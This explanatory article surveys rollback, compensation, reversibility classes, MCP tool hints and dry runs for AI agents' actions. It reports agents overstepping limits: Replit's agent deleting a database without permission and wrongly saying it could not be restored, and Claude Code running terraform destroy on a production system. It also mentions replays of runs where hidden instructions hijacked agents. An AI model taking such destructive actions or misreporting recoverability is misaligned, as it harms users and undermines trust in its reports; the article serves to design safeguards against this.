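# Rollback and recovery for the actions of AI agents: dry runs, canaries, version control, snapshots and lineage records

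## What it takes to undo an agent's action

An AI agent is an AI model that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through a tool and reads the result. Agents edit files, reconfigure servers, delete records, send payments and run experiments, and some of these actions are wrong. The two basic remedies are rollback and compensation. Rollback returns a system to a state recorded earlier. Compensation leaves the mistaken action in the history and offsets it with a new one, as a refund offsets a charge. Engineers developed both to deal with computer crashes and operator mistakes, decades before agents existed, and much of that work applies to agents.

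### The agent loop and the traces it leaves

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to use one of those tools, for example to run a command, write a file or issue a refund. If the response is a tool call, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message instead of a tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of calls, and the changes are already on the user's machine by the time the final message appears.

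A chatbot's error is a wrong statement, which a reader can notice and discard. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts this with the same error made by an AI with tools, which causes a change that remains after the conversation ends. The change can affect files, running systems, stored data or the outside world.

In a hypothetical case, an online shop's manager asks an agent to cut refunds on opened goods by 10 percent, but the agent misreads the request and applies the cut to all goods. It edits the file that holds the refund formula, which has no effect until a program loads the file. It changes a live setting, so the shop's website immediately uses the new formula for every visitor. It deletes some rows of old refund rates from the database, mistaking them for leftovers. Then it issues three waiting refunds for unopened goods, each 10 percent too low, and emails the customers to explain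 the amount. The shop has no control over the customers who now have the money and the emails.

### Exact undo

An action *a* takes a system from state *s* to state *s′*. An exact undo is a further action or series of actions, *u*, for which *u(s′) = s*.

Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, define reversibility more strictly for automated planning, the branch of computer science that searches for sequences of actions that reach a goal. They treat a state as the set of facts true at a given moment. An action *a* deletes some facts from state *s* and adds others, producing the new state *s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)*. They call an action uniformly reversible over a set of states if one fixed sequence of actions restores the starting state whenever the action is applied in a state from that set.

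The word "every" makes this requirement hard to meet. If an action switches on a setting that was off, switching it off again restores the old state. If the setting was already on, the action changed nothing, and switching it off introduces an error. Both starting points lead to the same *s′*, so no procedure that uses only *s′* can reliably restore the right one. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) lists setting and unsetting a flag as an exactly reversible pair, but this holds only if the flag's earlier value is known. The shop's deleted rows pose the same problem on a larger scale, since the table looks the same afterwards whatever the rows contained. Unless something else in the system preserves the lost information, exact undo requires a record made before the action.

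Even with a perfect record, *u(s′) = s* is too weak a goal, because it ignores changes made between the agent's action and the undo. Suppose the agent edits the refund file at ten o'clock, a colleague corrects a tax rate in the same file at eleven, and someone notices the agent's mistake at noon. Restoring the copy from before ten satisfies the formula but loses the tax correction. If *b* is the colleague's change, the file is now in state *b(s′)*, and the shop wants *b(s)*, which has the colleague's change without the agent's. Legitimate changes like *b*, made after the agent's action, are called later work.

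Undoing an agent's action can also erase work that someone else did afterwards. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) demonstrates this in two tests. In the first, a simulated agent edited four small text files, someone else's later edit was added to each, and each whole file was then restored from its saved copy. This erased the later edit in all four files, even when it was in a different paragraph from the agent's. In the second, the agent created a database table, another writer inserted a row, and the undo dropped the table along with the row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that only compared "before" with "after" would have passed. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to expose the problem, so the results don't show how often it occurs in practice, but they do support the paper's advice to test separately whether the mistake was removed and whether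 later work survived.

Sometimes *b(s)* is itself unclear. If a support worker reads the new rule and promises a customer the lower amount, removing the agent's edit does not show what the worker would have promised without it.

### Rollback, compensation and the recovery boundary

Zhai and colleagues divide an agent's state into the context, which is the text the model works from, and the world. A program can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but the world can be rolled back only partially. Cutting the shop agent's context back to the start of the task would remove its record of the three refunds but would not reverse the refunds.

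Many actions on the world have no exact inverse, only a compensation that leaves things acceptable. Zhai and colleagues give the examples of sending a correction after a mistaken email and cancelling a ticket for a fee. They argue that no improvement in the model removes the burden of such repairs: "A better planner cannot unsend an email that has already been delivered." Their proof is short because the result follows almost directly from how they define the categories. In practice, reducing the harm from mistakes requires changing the tools or the order of work, for instance by adding a cancellation function or putting irreversible steps last.

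Compensation also leaves some effects of the original action in place. The shop can pay each of its three customers the missing 10 percent, but they will have gone without the money for a while, and one may already have complained in public or bought elsewhere. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, call this phantom compensation. In their example, a company withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it, but the withdrawal doesn't undo what the supplier did.

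The recovery boundary separates the state that a rollback restores from the state that it leaves alone. Consequences beyond it, such as a delivered email or a completed payment, are external effects. The boundary depends on the mechanism, and a claim of exact restoration means little until someone states where the boundary is. When Waghmare and Sufi tested undo in Git, a program that keeps successive versions of files, they defined exact restoration as a match in the latest version on the branch, the changes staged for the next version, the working files and the markers of an unfinished merge. They excluded Git's internal logs and timestamps.

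The word "rollback" can hide the differences between several kinds of recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, distinguishes between reversing a fact in an agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing a side effect such as a payment. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any of these, and undoing side effects is the rarest.

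### Three requirements for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. First, someone must have recorded the prior state in full, in a version history or a copy made before the action. Second, the actor must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. Third, no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

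The conditions are independent, so a log of every payment can satisfy the first without helping to meet the other two. The assessment below applies all three conditions to the agent's five steps, assuming the shop runs in the usual way.

| Agent's step | Full record of the prior state | Authority to write it back | No outsider has seen or acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the refund file | Yes, if the shop keeps versions | Yes | Yes, until a program uses the file |
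| Changes the live setting | Only if someone saved the old value | Usually | No, once a customer has seen a wrong amount |
| Deletes old rows | Only if a backup holds them | Often only an administrator has it | Yes, if the rows were internal |
| Issues three refunds | Yes, in the payment records | No, the customers hold the money | No |
| Emails the customers | Yes, in the mailbox | No | No |

Whether the change to the live setting can be fully undone may depend on how much time has passed. In the first few seconds, restoring the old value may undo the change exactly. An hour later, customers have made decisions based on wrong amounts, and the same command restores the setting without reversing those decisions.

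### Older roots: transactions and the undoable email store

Database transactions were an early way to avoid leaving a job half finished. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a transaction as a group of actions that either all take effect (the transaction commits) or have no effect (it aborts). In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, Gray explained that the system keeps a journal of old values and writes them back on request. The undo command in a word processor works the same way.

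Gray made an exception for "real actions", such as a cash dispenser paying out money, which nobody can undo. Once a transaction has committed, only another transaction can alter its effects. If someone receives too little pay, the remedy is another transaction that pays the rest. The shop's three customers are in the same position. Gray likened this to bookkeeping, where accountants never alter the books but annotate an error and add a compensating entry. Later database researchers extended the idea to sagas, which are long chains of transactions with a compensation for each step.

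A journal of old values does not by itself protect later work. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, took on that problem with an email store whose human administrator could undo mistakes in three steps:

1. **Rewind.** The administrator returns the whole system, operating system included, to a snapshot, which is a copy of all its data at one moment.
2. **Repair.** The administrator changes whatever caused the trouble, with no restriction on what the change may be.
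3. **Replay.** The undo system runs the users' activity since the snapshot again, this time on the repaired system.

Replay depends on what the system has logged. A program between the users and the mail server intercepted each request before the server processed it, and stored the intention ("delete this message") instead of the resulting change on the disk. Suppose an administrator misconfigures a spam filter, and the server discards good mail for a day. Restoring last night's backup removes the bad filter but also everything that arrived since. Replay sends the day's deliveries through the corrected filter, which recovers the good mail. In the notation used earlier, the system reaches *b(s)* by carrying out *b* again.

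A second run can contradict what people saw during the first. The corrected filter may remove a message that a user has already read, or a user may have deleted a message because of text that is different in the second run. Brown and Patterson's system compared the original output with the replayed output and, where they conflicted, usually put an explanatory message in the user's mailbox. It could also cancel a later deletion that might have been based on the altered content, and let the user decide.

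Brown and Patterson delayed the final rejection of undeliverable mail so that mistakes could be corrected first, but they did not try to unsend email. The system immediately notified the sender that delivery had failed and that it would keep trying, then typically sent the final rejection four hours later. In the meantime, an administrator could repair the fault and deliver the message. Once the final rejection had gone out, replay left the message undelivered because the system could not determine what the sender had done in response.

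The undo system's overhead was moderate. With 10,000 simulated users, the added time ranged from 62 milliseconds for an empty mail-delivery session to 484 milliseconds for the median mail-reading session, and three weeks of logs would fit on a 120-gigabyte disk. Rewinding took almost ten minutes, mostly because of a workaround for the storage hardware. The hardware's own restore function needed about eight seconds. Replay ran 1.3 times as fast as requests had arrived at peak load, so replaying half an hour of peak traffic took about 23 minutes. The paper reports no trial with real administrators.

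The method also relies heavily on a narrow interface. Thirteen types of operation covered the commonly used functions of email, and describing them for the undo system took one person about two months of work. An agent with access to a command line, a database and a payment service can perform many more types of operation.

### What agents change

Human operators also delete the wrong table, but there is less time to notice the mistake when an agent makes it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn of Claude Code, its programming agent, lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. People had some involvement in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that involvement is lower on complex tasks partly because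 approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

In the same sample of 998,481 tool calls, about 8,000 (0.8 percent) appeared irreversible. The figure is rough because Anthropic's own model classified the calls, one at a time and with little view of the customers' systems. Even a rate this low matters in a long turn. If irreversible calls were evenly spread, which they surely are not, a turn of 200 calls would contain one or two. *Designing for Doubt* points out that an irreversible step early in a task limits the corrections available for everything that follows.

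Agents also carry out sequences of actions that nobody planned. The programmer of a database transaction knows which actions it contains and marks where it begins and ends. An agent picks each call after reading the result of the last, often using tools from unrelated companies. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros that books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. An error handler on either booking call would not have run, because neither call failed.

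An agent may not know what its tools can destroy. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets suppliers label a tool as destructive or not. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on public MCP servers and found an applicable label of this kind on only 12.9 percent. That figure is low partly because suppliers mark more than half of the tools as read-only, and the label has no meaning for those. But 26 percent of the tools had no annotations at all.

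Telling the model to be careful only partly solves the problem. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) instructed a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to ask for confirmation before any irreversible action. In 498 office tasks, it made 94 destructive calls without asking. It usually asked before deleting things but rarely before sending email, which Kovalenko and Redchych count as destructive because the recipients will have read it. Training on examples eliminated these violations for familiar tools, but much of the improvement did not carry over to tools the model had not seen before. Larger models may well do better, but they still rely on the same labels, which are often missing.

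An agent can also be wrong about what is recoverable. In July 2025, Replit's programming agent deleted a database without permission and told its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, that it could not be restored. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, the deletion was reversed using checkpoints, which are saved states a system can return to. Replit then changed the agent to search the company's documentation for more accurate information.

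## Classifying actions by how far they can be reversed

After Replit's agent deleted the database, it misjudged what could be recovered. A reversibility classifier makes that judgement before a tool call runs, using written records about each tool instead of the model's own assessment. It assigns the proposed call to a class, and a second program, the gate, then either lets the call through or stops to ask a person.

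### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi sort calls into five classes, each with a suggested degree of autonomy.

| Class | Criterion | Suggested autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The call meets all three conditions for exact restoration | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches a state the owner accepts as equivalent, at a limited and predictable cost | Ask, or draw on a budget approved in advance |
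| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort; changes to access, credentials, availability or physical objects also belong here | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | The call discloses information, destroys something for good, or has another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act without explicit permission |

If a call has several effects, the least reversible one determines its class. The class is based on the tool working as intended. It does not measure severity, so a compensable action can still do serious harm before the compensation takes effect.

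The online shop's agent takes actions at most levels of the scale. Reading the refund file is R0. Editing it is R1 if the shop keeps versions and no program has loaded the new version. Changing the live setting cannot be R1, because customers see the new amounts at once. R2 is defensible if the shop can list the affected customers and estimate the cost of repaying them; otherwise R3 is safer. Deleting the old rows is R4 without a backup and R3 if an administrator has to restore them. The deletion is R1 only if the agent itself has a copy and permission to write it back.

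The refund tool is R3, because if a refund is too large, the shop depends on the customer to return the money. These refunds could be corrected as R2, by paying each customer the missing 10 percent, but the classifier runs before anyone knows what the mistake will be. The shop could justify R2 for refunds below some limit if it is willing to write off an overpayment of that size.

The emails are R4. Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders as disclosure, even if someone can delete the stored message later. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable. The stricter reading seems right when the email reveals something confidential, and the looser one when it only contains a wrong figure. Waghmare and Sufi make an exception for incidental notifications, such as an automatic message about a changed record, and classify those calls by the change. They acknowledge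 that reviewers can reasonably draw this line elsewhere.

### From a tool call to a class

The classifier looks up the tool in a registry, which gives each tool a base class that reflects its broadest possible effect. Rules can then lower the class for particular arguments, the values the agent supplies with the call. The classifier checks the rules in order and applies the first match. If an argument is missing or matches no rule, the base class applies.

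A rule that lowers a call's class has to describe a narrow, harmless form of the call, not just check that alarming words are absent. A database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can invoke a function that changes something, so Waghmare and Sufi do not accept the first word as proof that the command is harmless. A file-editing tool's preview mode is easier to identify because the tool has a specific argument for it.

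The classifier assigns an unknown tool to R4 unless a trusted supplier has labelled it in a way the classifier can translate. Operators can override a class if they record a reason, but they cannot lower the class of an action while it still counts as a disclosure.

The most useful override lowers a call to R1 when a copy of the prior state exists. Suppose the shop's deletion tool has a base class of R4. The shop declares which rows it will copy, how to restore them and how long it will keep the copy. Before each deletion, the classifier must receive confirmation that the copy exists. If the copying fails, the call returns to R4 and the gate refers it to a person. The audit record for the deletion includes a reference to the copy. The copy can restore only the rows, so it cannot justify a lower class for a deletion that also triggers a payment or an email.

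Waghmare and Sufi's program checks the declaration and the confirmation, but whoever runs the system has to make the copy, test whether it is complete and look for effects that nobody declared.

An action's class can also depend on what the agent did earlier. A session guard tracks the agent's calls. Once the agent has read data, the guard raises the class to R4 for any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. Fetching a web page is R0 by itself, but an agent that has just read customer records could put them into the address it requests.

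By default, the released gate prompts for approval before R2, R3 and R4 calls. It leaves R0 and R1 calls to the agent software's existing permission rules, so even an R0 call may need approval.

### Hints in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a simpler vocabulary. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* defines four yes-or-no hints:

- **Read-only:** the tool does not modify its environment.
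- **Destructive:** the tool can do more than add things.
- **Idempotent:** repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect.
- **Open-world:** the tool can interact with outside parties or sources, as a web search does.

If a supplier leaves the hints out, clients (the programs that run the agents) should assume the riskiest value for all four. In a review of the hints, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that some clients do this more strictly than others.

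They often have to fall back on the defaults. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 1,626 of 2,766 tools, or 58.8 percent. The share was only 26 percent in Trofimov and Novikov's larger collection, so it evidently depends on how researchers choose the servers. Suppliers in the random sample labelled either all of a server's tools (72 servers) or none (122).

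A client can't rely on the server to require confirmation before a destructive action. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) estimates that about 90 percent of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server. The estimate combines a wider audit with the destructive tools found in a manual review, in which two people examined 1,519 tools in 40 code repositories and judged 319 to be destructive. An automated search of the same repositories had flagged only 54 of those 319, which suggests that scanning code is an unreliable way to find dangerous tools.

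None of the four hints describes how to undo a call, who may do so, what it costs or how long it remains possible. Waghmare and Sufi mapped the hints to their classes: read-only tools became R0, closed-world tools that only add things R1, closed-world destructive tools R3, and open-world tools R4. No combination of hints maps to R2, because the hints cannot express compensation.

They then compared the translation with their own registry of 536 tools on 20 servers. They found hints to compare for 481 tools, and 118 of these (24.5 percent) had a different class in the translation than in the registry. The translated class was higher for 85 tools and lower for 33. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether the gate would require approval. With the hints, the gate would have let through 20 tools that it would have stopped with the registry, and stopped 41 that it would have let through with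 the registry.

### Checking the registry's labels

Those comparisons depend on the accuracy of the registry, which Waghmare and Sufi drafted with AI assistance. It places 333 of the 536 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the tools that change anything are therefore in R4, the irreversible class.

Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, deliberately weighted towards the rarer classes. He rated 148 and left two undecided for lack of evidence. His rating matched the registry's for 75 tools, was higher for 67 and was lower for six. This is weak evidence in either direction because Sufi is a co-author, there was no second reviewer, and he approved an AI's suggestions in batches for 139 of the ratings. At least one suggestion was wrong. The AI proposed R0 for a browser search tool, overlooking an option that writes the results to a file.

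Sufi agreed with 28 of the 34 R0 labels in the sample and 30 of the 34 R4 labels, but with only one of the 31 R1 labels. He moved 15 of the other R1 tools to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The disagreements often concerned whether outsiders might have seen the change and who could carry out the recovery. Such assumptions matter most for R1, because that class allows an agent to change things without asking first.

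### Replaying recorded runs

To see what a gate based on these classes would stop, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs, all produced by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The runs came from two public benchmarks, one that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads and one that simulates customer service. At each recorded call, they checked whether a given policy would have paused the run for approval.

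The hidden instructions had succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible in 29 of these. The session guard would have paused before that action in all 29, and a simpler policy of asking before every call that writes something would have paused in 18. The whole difference comes from the treatment of web visits, since the guard's result also fell to 18 when Waghmare and Sufi counted a web visit as an ordinary read.

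Finer classes did not reduce the number of interruptions. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, the session guard would have required 1,904 approvals and the simpler policy 1,895. The two policies required the same number of approvals in every customer-service run, and those runs accounted for most of the total. One reason is that the replay included no pre-approved budget, so R2 calls needed approval, as R3 and R4 calls did. Saving the prior state also made almost no difference, because only 15 recorded calls qualified for it and only one of those was in a run without an attack.

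The replay also continues after each hypothetical pause, whereas a real refusal would have changed what the agent did next. The results show where a gate would have required approval, but they don't show whether people would have made sensible decisions.

### One tool name, several classes

Waghmare and Sufi's registry labels closing a browser tab R3, but whether that is right depends on what is in the tab. They tested this by closing a tab that held an unfinished draft in a web form, then trying to recover the text by either opening the address again or using the browser's command for reopening a closed tab.

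| How the page stored the draft | Address opened afresh, all three browsers | Tab reopened, Chromium and Firefox | Tab reopened, Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, not saved | Nothing | Full text | Nothing |
| Storage that lasts for the tab's session | Nothing | Full text | Nothing |
| Saved in the browser after every edit | Full text | Full text | Full text |
| Only the first edit saved in the browser | First edit only | Full text | First edit only |
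| Editor with formatting, not saved | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The same call can therefore be harmless or destroy an hour's writing. Chromium and Firefox ran under automation without a visible window, while Safari ran on an ordinary desktop, so the browsers alone may not explain the difference in results. Even with the most reliable design, which saved the draft after every edit, the draft survived a restart of Chromium or Firefox only when the browser reopened with the same user profile.

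An R1 label for closing tabs must therefore specify the editor, browser and recovery method it applies to. If a registry entry contains only the tool's name, its label has to be based on the least reversible case.

### POLAR: searching for an inverse

Instead of looking up a class, a program can try to work out how it would undo the call. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, do this with an ontology, a formal description of what each tool changes and which other tool could reverse the change. A person writes it by hand for each field of work. It assigns each possible undo step a score, *φ*, between 0 and 1:

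- An exact inverse scores *w*, the author's confidence in that entry.
- A change that is reversible only under some condition scores *w* if the condition currently holds and 0 if it does not.
- A compensation scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* stands for what the compensation fails to recover, such as a cancellation fee.
- Using up something irreplaceable, or causing an effect outside the system, scores 0.

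The program works backwards from the proposed call and assembles a sequence of undo steps. The sequence's score is the lowest score among its steps, *φ(π)* = min *φ(u)* over all steps *u* in the sequence *π*, so a single email would reduce the score of an otherwise reversible sequence to 0. POLAR blocks the call if the score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, a compensation scores 0.855 and the call goes ahead. If the loss is 0.2, the score is 0.76 and POLAR blocks the call.

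Unlike a label alone, POLAR's recovery plan lets a person read the proposed steps before approving the call. However, POLAR never runs those steps, so an error in the ontology can produce a convincing plan that would fail.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telephone company, using six models and 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and business. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations. The clearest gains were in the airline tasks, where four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, with Qwen3-8B rising from 0.351 to 0.462. The two strongest models did worse with POLAR on both airline and retail tasks, and gpt-oss-120B's retail score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

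The retail losses make sense because POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges for having effects outside the system, though customers may legitimately ask for both. An irreversible action is not a mistake if the customer wants it. POLAR includes a gate that asks for confirmation, which would in principle handle such cases better, but Kang and colleagues withheld its results because their records conflicted.

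Even the airline gains may owe little to the search for an inverse. In one test, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses. The airline ontology has none, so this setting blocked nearly every change. Qwen3-8B still gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the full method in the same set of tests. Blocking nearly all of a weak agent's changes seems to have helped about as much as working out which ones were reversible. The scores measure completed tasks, so they do not show how much harm POLAR prevented.

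### The reversible share of a task

Zhai and colleagues apply the idea to whole tasks. They sort actions into four classes: those that leave the world unchanged, which they call idempotent (a narrower meaning than in MCP), and those that are reversible, compensable or irreversible. The reversibility ratio of a task is the share of its available tools in the first two classes:

*ρ* = (tools that change nothing + exactly reversible tools) / all available tools

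The ratio depends only on the tools, so a designer can calculate it before the agent starts. Suppose the shop's agent can read files, edit files, change settings, delete rows, issue refunds and send email. If the shop records old files and settings, three of the six tools count towards the ratio, and *ρ* is 0.5. If the deletion tool also saves the rows first, *ρ* rises to 0.67 without any change to the model.

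They infer that a run of *n* actions will include at least (1 − *ρ*)*n* with an unavoidable cost. This holds only if the agent uses every tool equally often, and real agents read far more than they delete. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, 21 percent of tools are R4, while Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of its agents' calls were irreversible. The two samples are very different, but a count of tools is a poor guide to how often an agent uses the irreversible ones.

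Zhai and colleagues tested the theory on simulated tasks in which the user changed the request partway through. Their method goes back to just before the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, compensates where it can, and continues from there. In the main runs, which used DeepSeek-V3, another model graded the results from 1 to 5. The method averaged 3.07, close to the 3.17 for undoing everything and starting again. It discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for the full restart.

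The ratio predicted the results only roughly. The method scored 3.70 when every tool was reversible, then 3.06, 2.84 and 2.92 as the ratio fell to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Most of the drop came with the first tools that were not exactly reversible. At the two lowest ratios, an agent that read the new request and carried on without undoing anything scored at least as well. The researchers had also labelled every simulated tool correctly in advance, so the experiment did not test labelling, the hardest part of using the ratio in practice.

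### Whether labels invite false confidence

When the hints were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, questioned how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". A server can label a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, therefore requires clients to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server. Even an honest label can mislead, because someone who sees "restorable" may stop checking whether the backup works. Sufi's review suggests that many R1 labels would not justify that trust.

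Waghmare and Sufi reply that an explicit label can be tested. A good entry names the state that the call affects, the authority needed to restore it, the information saved, the recovery action and the conditions under which it works. Anyone can carry out the recovery and check the result. When they tested a tool labelled R1, which records a new version in Git, the documented undo failed if a merge was unfinished. The test exposed a missing condition that a label saying only "reversible" would have left hidden.

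The reply is convincing for the few tools that someone has tested. All 738 of the registry's automated rule checks passed, but Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks show only that the program follows them. Their experiments with real effects cover a handful of tools, so most of the registry's labels are still informed guesses.

Defaulting to R4 makes wrong guesses less dangerous, since a class that is too high only adds an unnecessary approval, while one that is too low can lead to data loss. But Model Context Protocol reports that developers of autonomous agents tend to regard confirmations as friction and rely on isolated environments instead, so they may turn off a gate that requires approval too often. Testing the R1 labels first would address both problems, because a team can safely remove an approval for each label that a test confirms. The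 registry has only 31 R1 labels, few enough for a team to try every recovery on its own systems before relying on the label.

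## Dry runs: previewing an action before it takes effect

A dry run reports what a particular call would do without carrying it out, whereas a registry label describes the most harmful thing a tool can do. A dry run can therefore expose a mistake that depends on the call's arguments or the current state of the system. Engineers use the term for four different kinds of computation, ranging from a spelling check to a full rehearsal on a copy.

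### Four kinds of preview

The simplest preview checks only the form of a request. The command `bash -n` parses a shell command without running it, and a schema check confirms that a structured request has the right fields and value types. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a checker for shell commands that also looks up whether the program exists on the machine and accepts the chosen options. It caught 95.8 percent of 7,944 invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10 percent of 1,986 valid ones. Without the option check, it rejected no valid commands and still caught half of the invalid ones, because the test used equal numbers of four types of error and the two remaining checks always catch two of those types. Agents' real mistakes may have a very different mix, so that share may not hold in practice. The checker also doesn't test whether a command does what was intended, so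 a well-formed command that deletes the wrong folder passes.

With Terraform, a program made by HashiCorp, engineers or their agents write configuration files that describe the servers, networks and databases they want. Terraform keeps a state file that links each entry to a real object. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, `terraform plan` reads the current condition of the existing objects, compares the configuration with the recorded state, and proposes actions that would make the objects match the configuration. Nothing changes until `terraform apply` carries out those actions. A provider, which is a plug-in for one cloud service, makes the comparison, usually without submitting the change to the service.

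Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, can preview a change with a dry run on the real server. According to Kubernetes (2019), the server processes the preview like a normal request. It fills in default values, validates the request and passes it through admission controllers, which are plug-ins that can alter or reject it. It then returns the finished object without storing it. The preview therefore applies an organisation's own rules, which a locally computed difference may miss. Add-ons can also take part. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* explains that the preview runs Knative's own checks and fills in its defaults. But because the object isn't stored, the components that act on stored objects never process it, so a dry run can accept a program that needs more memory than any machine has.

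The most complete way to preview an action is to perform it where it can do no harm. In a database, an agent can open a transaction, delete the rows, check which ones are gone and then roll the transaction back. If the shop's agent had done this, it would have seen the old refund rates it was about to delete, though it might still have mistaken them for leftovers. An open transaction can stop other users from changing the same rows, so this method suits short operations.

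To preview changes to files, an agent needs to work on a copy. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) includes guidance for agents to run destructive checks on copies or temporary databases, then inspect the real files and services again in case the check changed them. Some laboratory robots can similarly simulate a protocol without moving any liquid.

### Reading a plan that replaces a database server

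Suppose the shop's database runs on a server rented from Amazon, and the manager asks the agent to encrypt its disk. In the Terraform configuration, the agent changes one attribute, `storage_encrypted`, from false to true. Amazon cannot encrypt the disk of an existing database server, so the provider can only make the server match the configuration by building another. A shortened plan would look like this:

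```
# aws_db_instance.shop must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "shop" {
      ~ endpoint          = "shop-db:5432" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true   # forces replacement
        # (48 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The symbol `-/+` means Terraform will destroy the server and then create a new one. The new server starts empty, because Terraform manages the server but not the orders stored on it. The last line is easy to misread because Terraform counts a replacement as one addition and one destruction, so it shows "0 to change" even though the plan would wipe out the shop's orders.

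A reviewer should start with the number of objects to destroy, then find each one and check whether it holds data. The comment "forces replacement" marks the attribute responsible. Two settings determine whether Amazon keeps a final snapshot of the old server and whether deletion protection would block the destruction. Terraform doesn't display them if the agent has not changed them, so the reviewer has to look them up in the configuration. Here the reviewer should reject the plan. The shop can instead encrypt its data by making an encrypted copy of a snapshot and starting a new server from the copy.

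An automatic rule can check the JSON version of the plan, which lists the actions for each object. The rule should stop any plan in which the list for a database, disk or user directory contains "delete". A replacement appears as "delete" and "create", in either order, so a rule that matches only lists with "delete" as the sole action would miss it. Terraform's detailed exit code is too coarse, because HashiCorp defines code 2 to mean only that the plan contains some change. Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting turns a plan to destroy the object into an error, but an agent that can edit the configuration can remove the setting, so the rule should run somewhere the agent cannot change.

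*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 programming sessions, describes a real case in which a developer wanted to let users log in without passwords. The agent's changes to the Terraform configuration recreated the user pool, Amazon's store of login accounts, and destroyed the existing users' data. Later changes would have deleted the pool again. The developer eventually told the agent to stop making changes and only plan a recovery.

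### Where previews mislead

A Terraform plan is only as accurate as the state file it is based on. In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the database of an online course platform, as he recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. When his agent, Claude Code, ran a plan, Terraform had no record of existing objects, so the plan was to create everything from scratch. Grigorev noticed the long list of objects to create and cancelled, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

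The agent began deleting the duplicates. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied in his old Terraform folder, and the agent unpacked it, replacing the new state file with the old one. The agent then ran `terraform destroy`, reasoning that this was the cleanest way to remove the duplicates. The old state file listed the production system, so Terraform destroyed it.

The two errors call for different safeguards, although Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The first plan was wrong but contained no deletions, so the rule for databases described above would not have stopped it. The warning sign was the number of resources it would create. Terraform can also preview a `destroy` command without carrying it out. That preview would have been accurate and would have listed the production database, but the command ran with automatic approval. Grigorev now reads every plan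 and runs the commands himself.

Some values do not exist until the change happens. In the shop's plan, Terraform lists the new server's address as "known after apply", along with any setting it derives from that address. An automatic rule cannot check these values in advance, so it has to either stop the plan or check the values afterwards.

A provider may also calculate a plan without accounting for all of the cloud service's rules. The service can then reject a planned change during `apply`, for instance because another customer already has the requested name. Terraform does not undo the changes it made before the rejection. Users can make planning faster with the option `-refresh=false`, which skips reading the real objects, but HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be incomplete or incorrect.

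Previews can have side effects. Kubernetes' *KEP-576*, the design document for the server-side dry run, describes an admission controller that updates the remaining quota with each request. The server therefore marks dry-run requests so that controllers can recognize them. It also rejects a dry run unless every controller is declared to have no side effects during dry runs, which is a safeguard only if the declarations are true.

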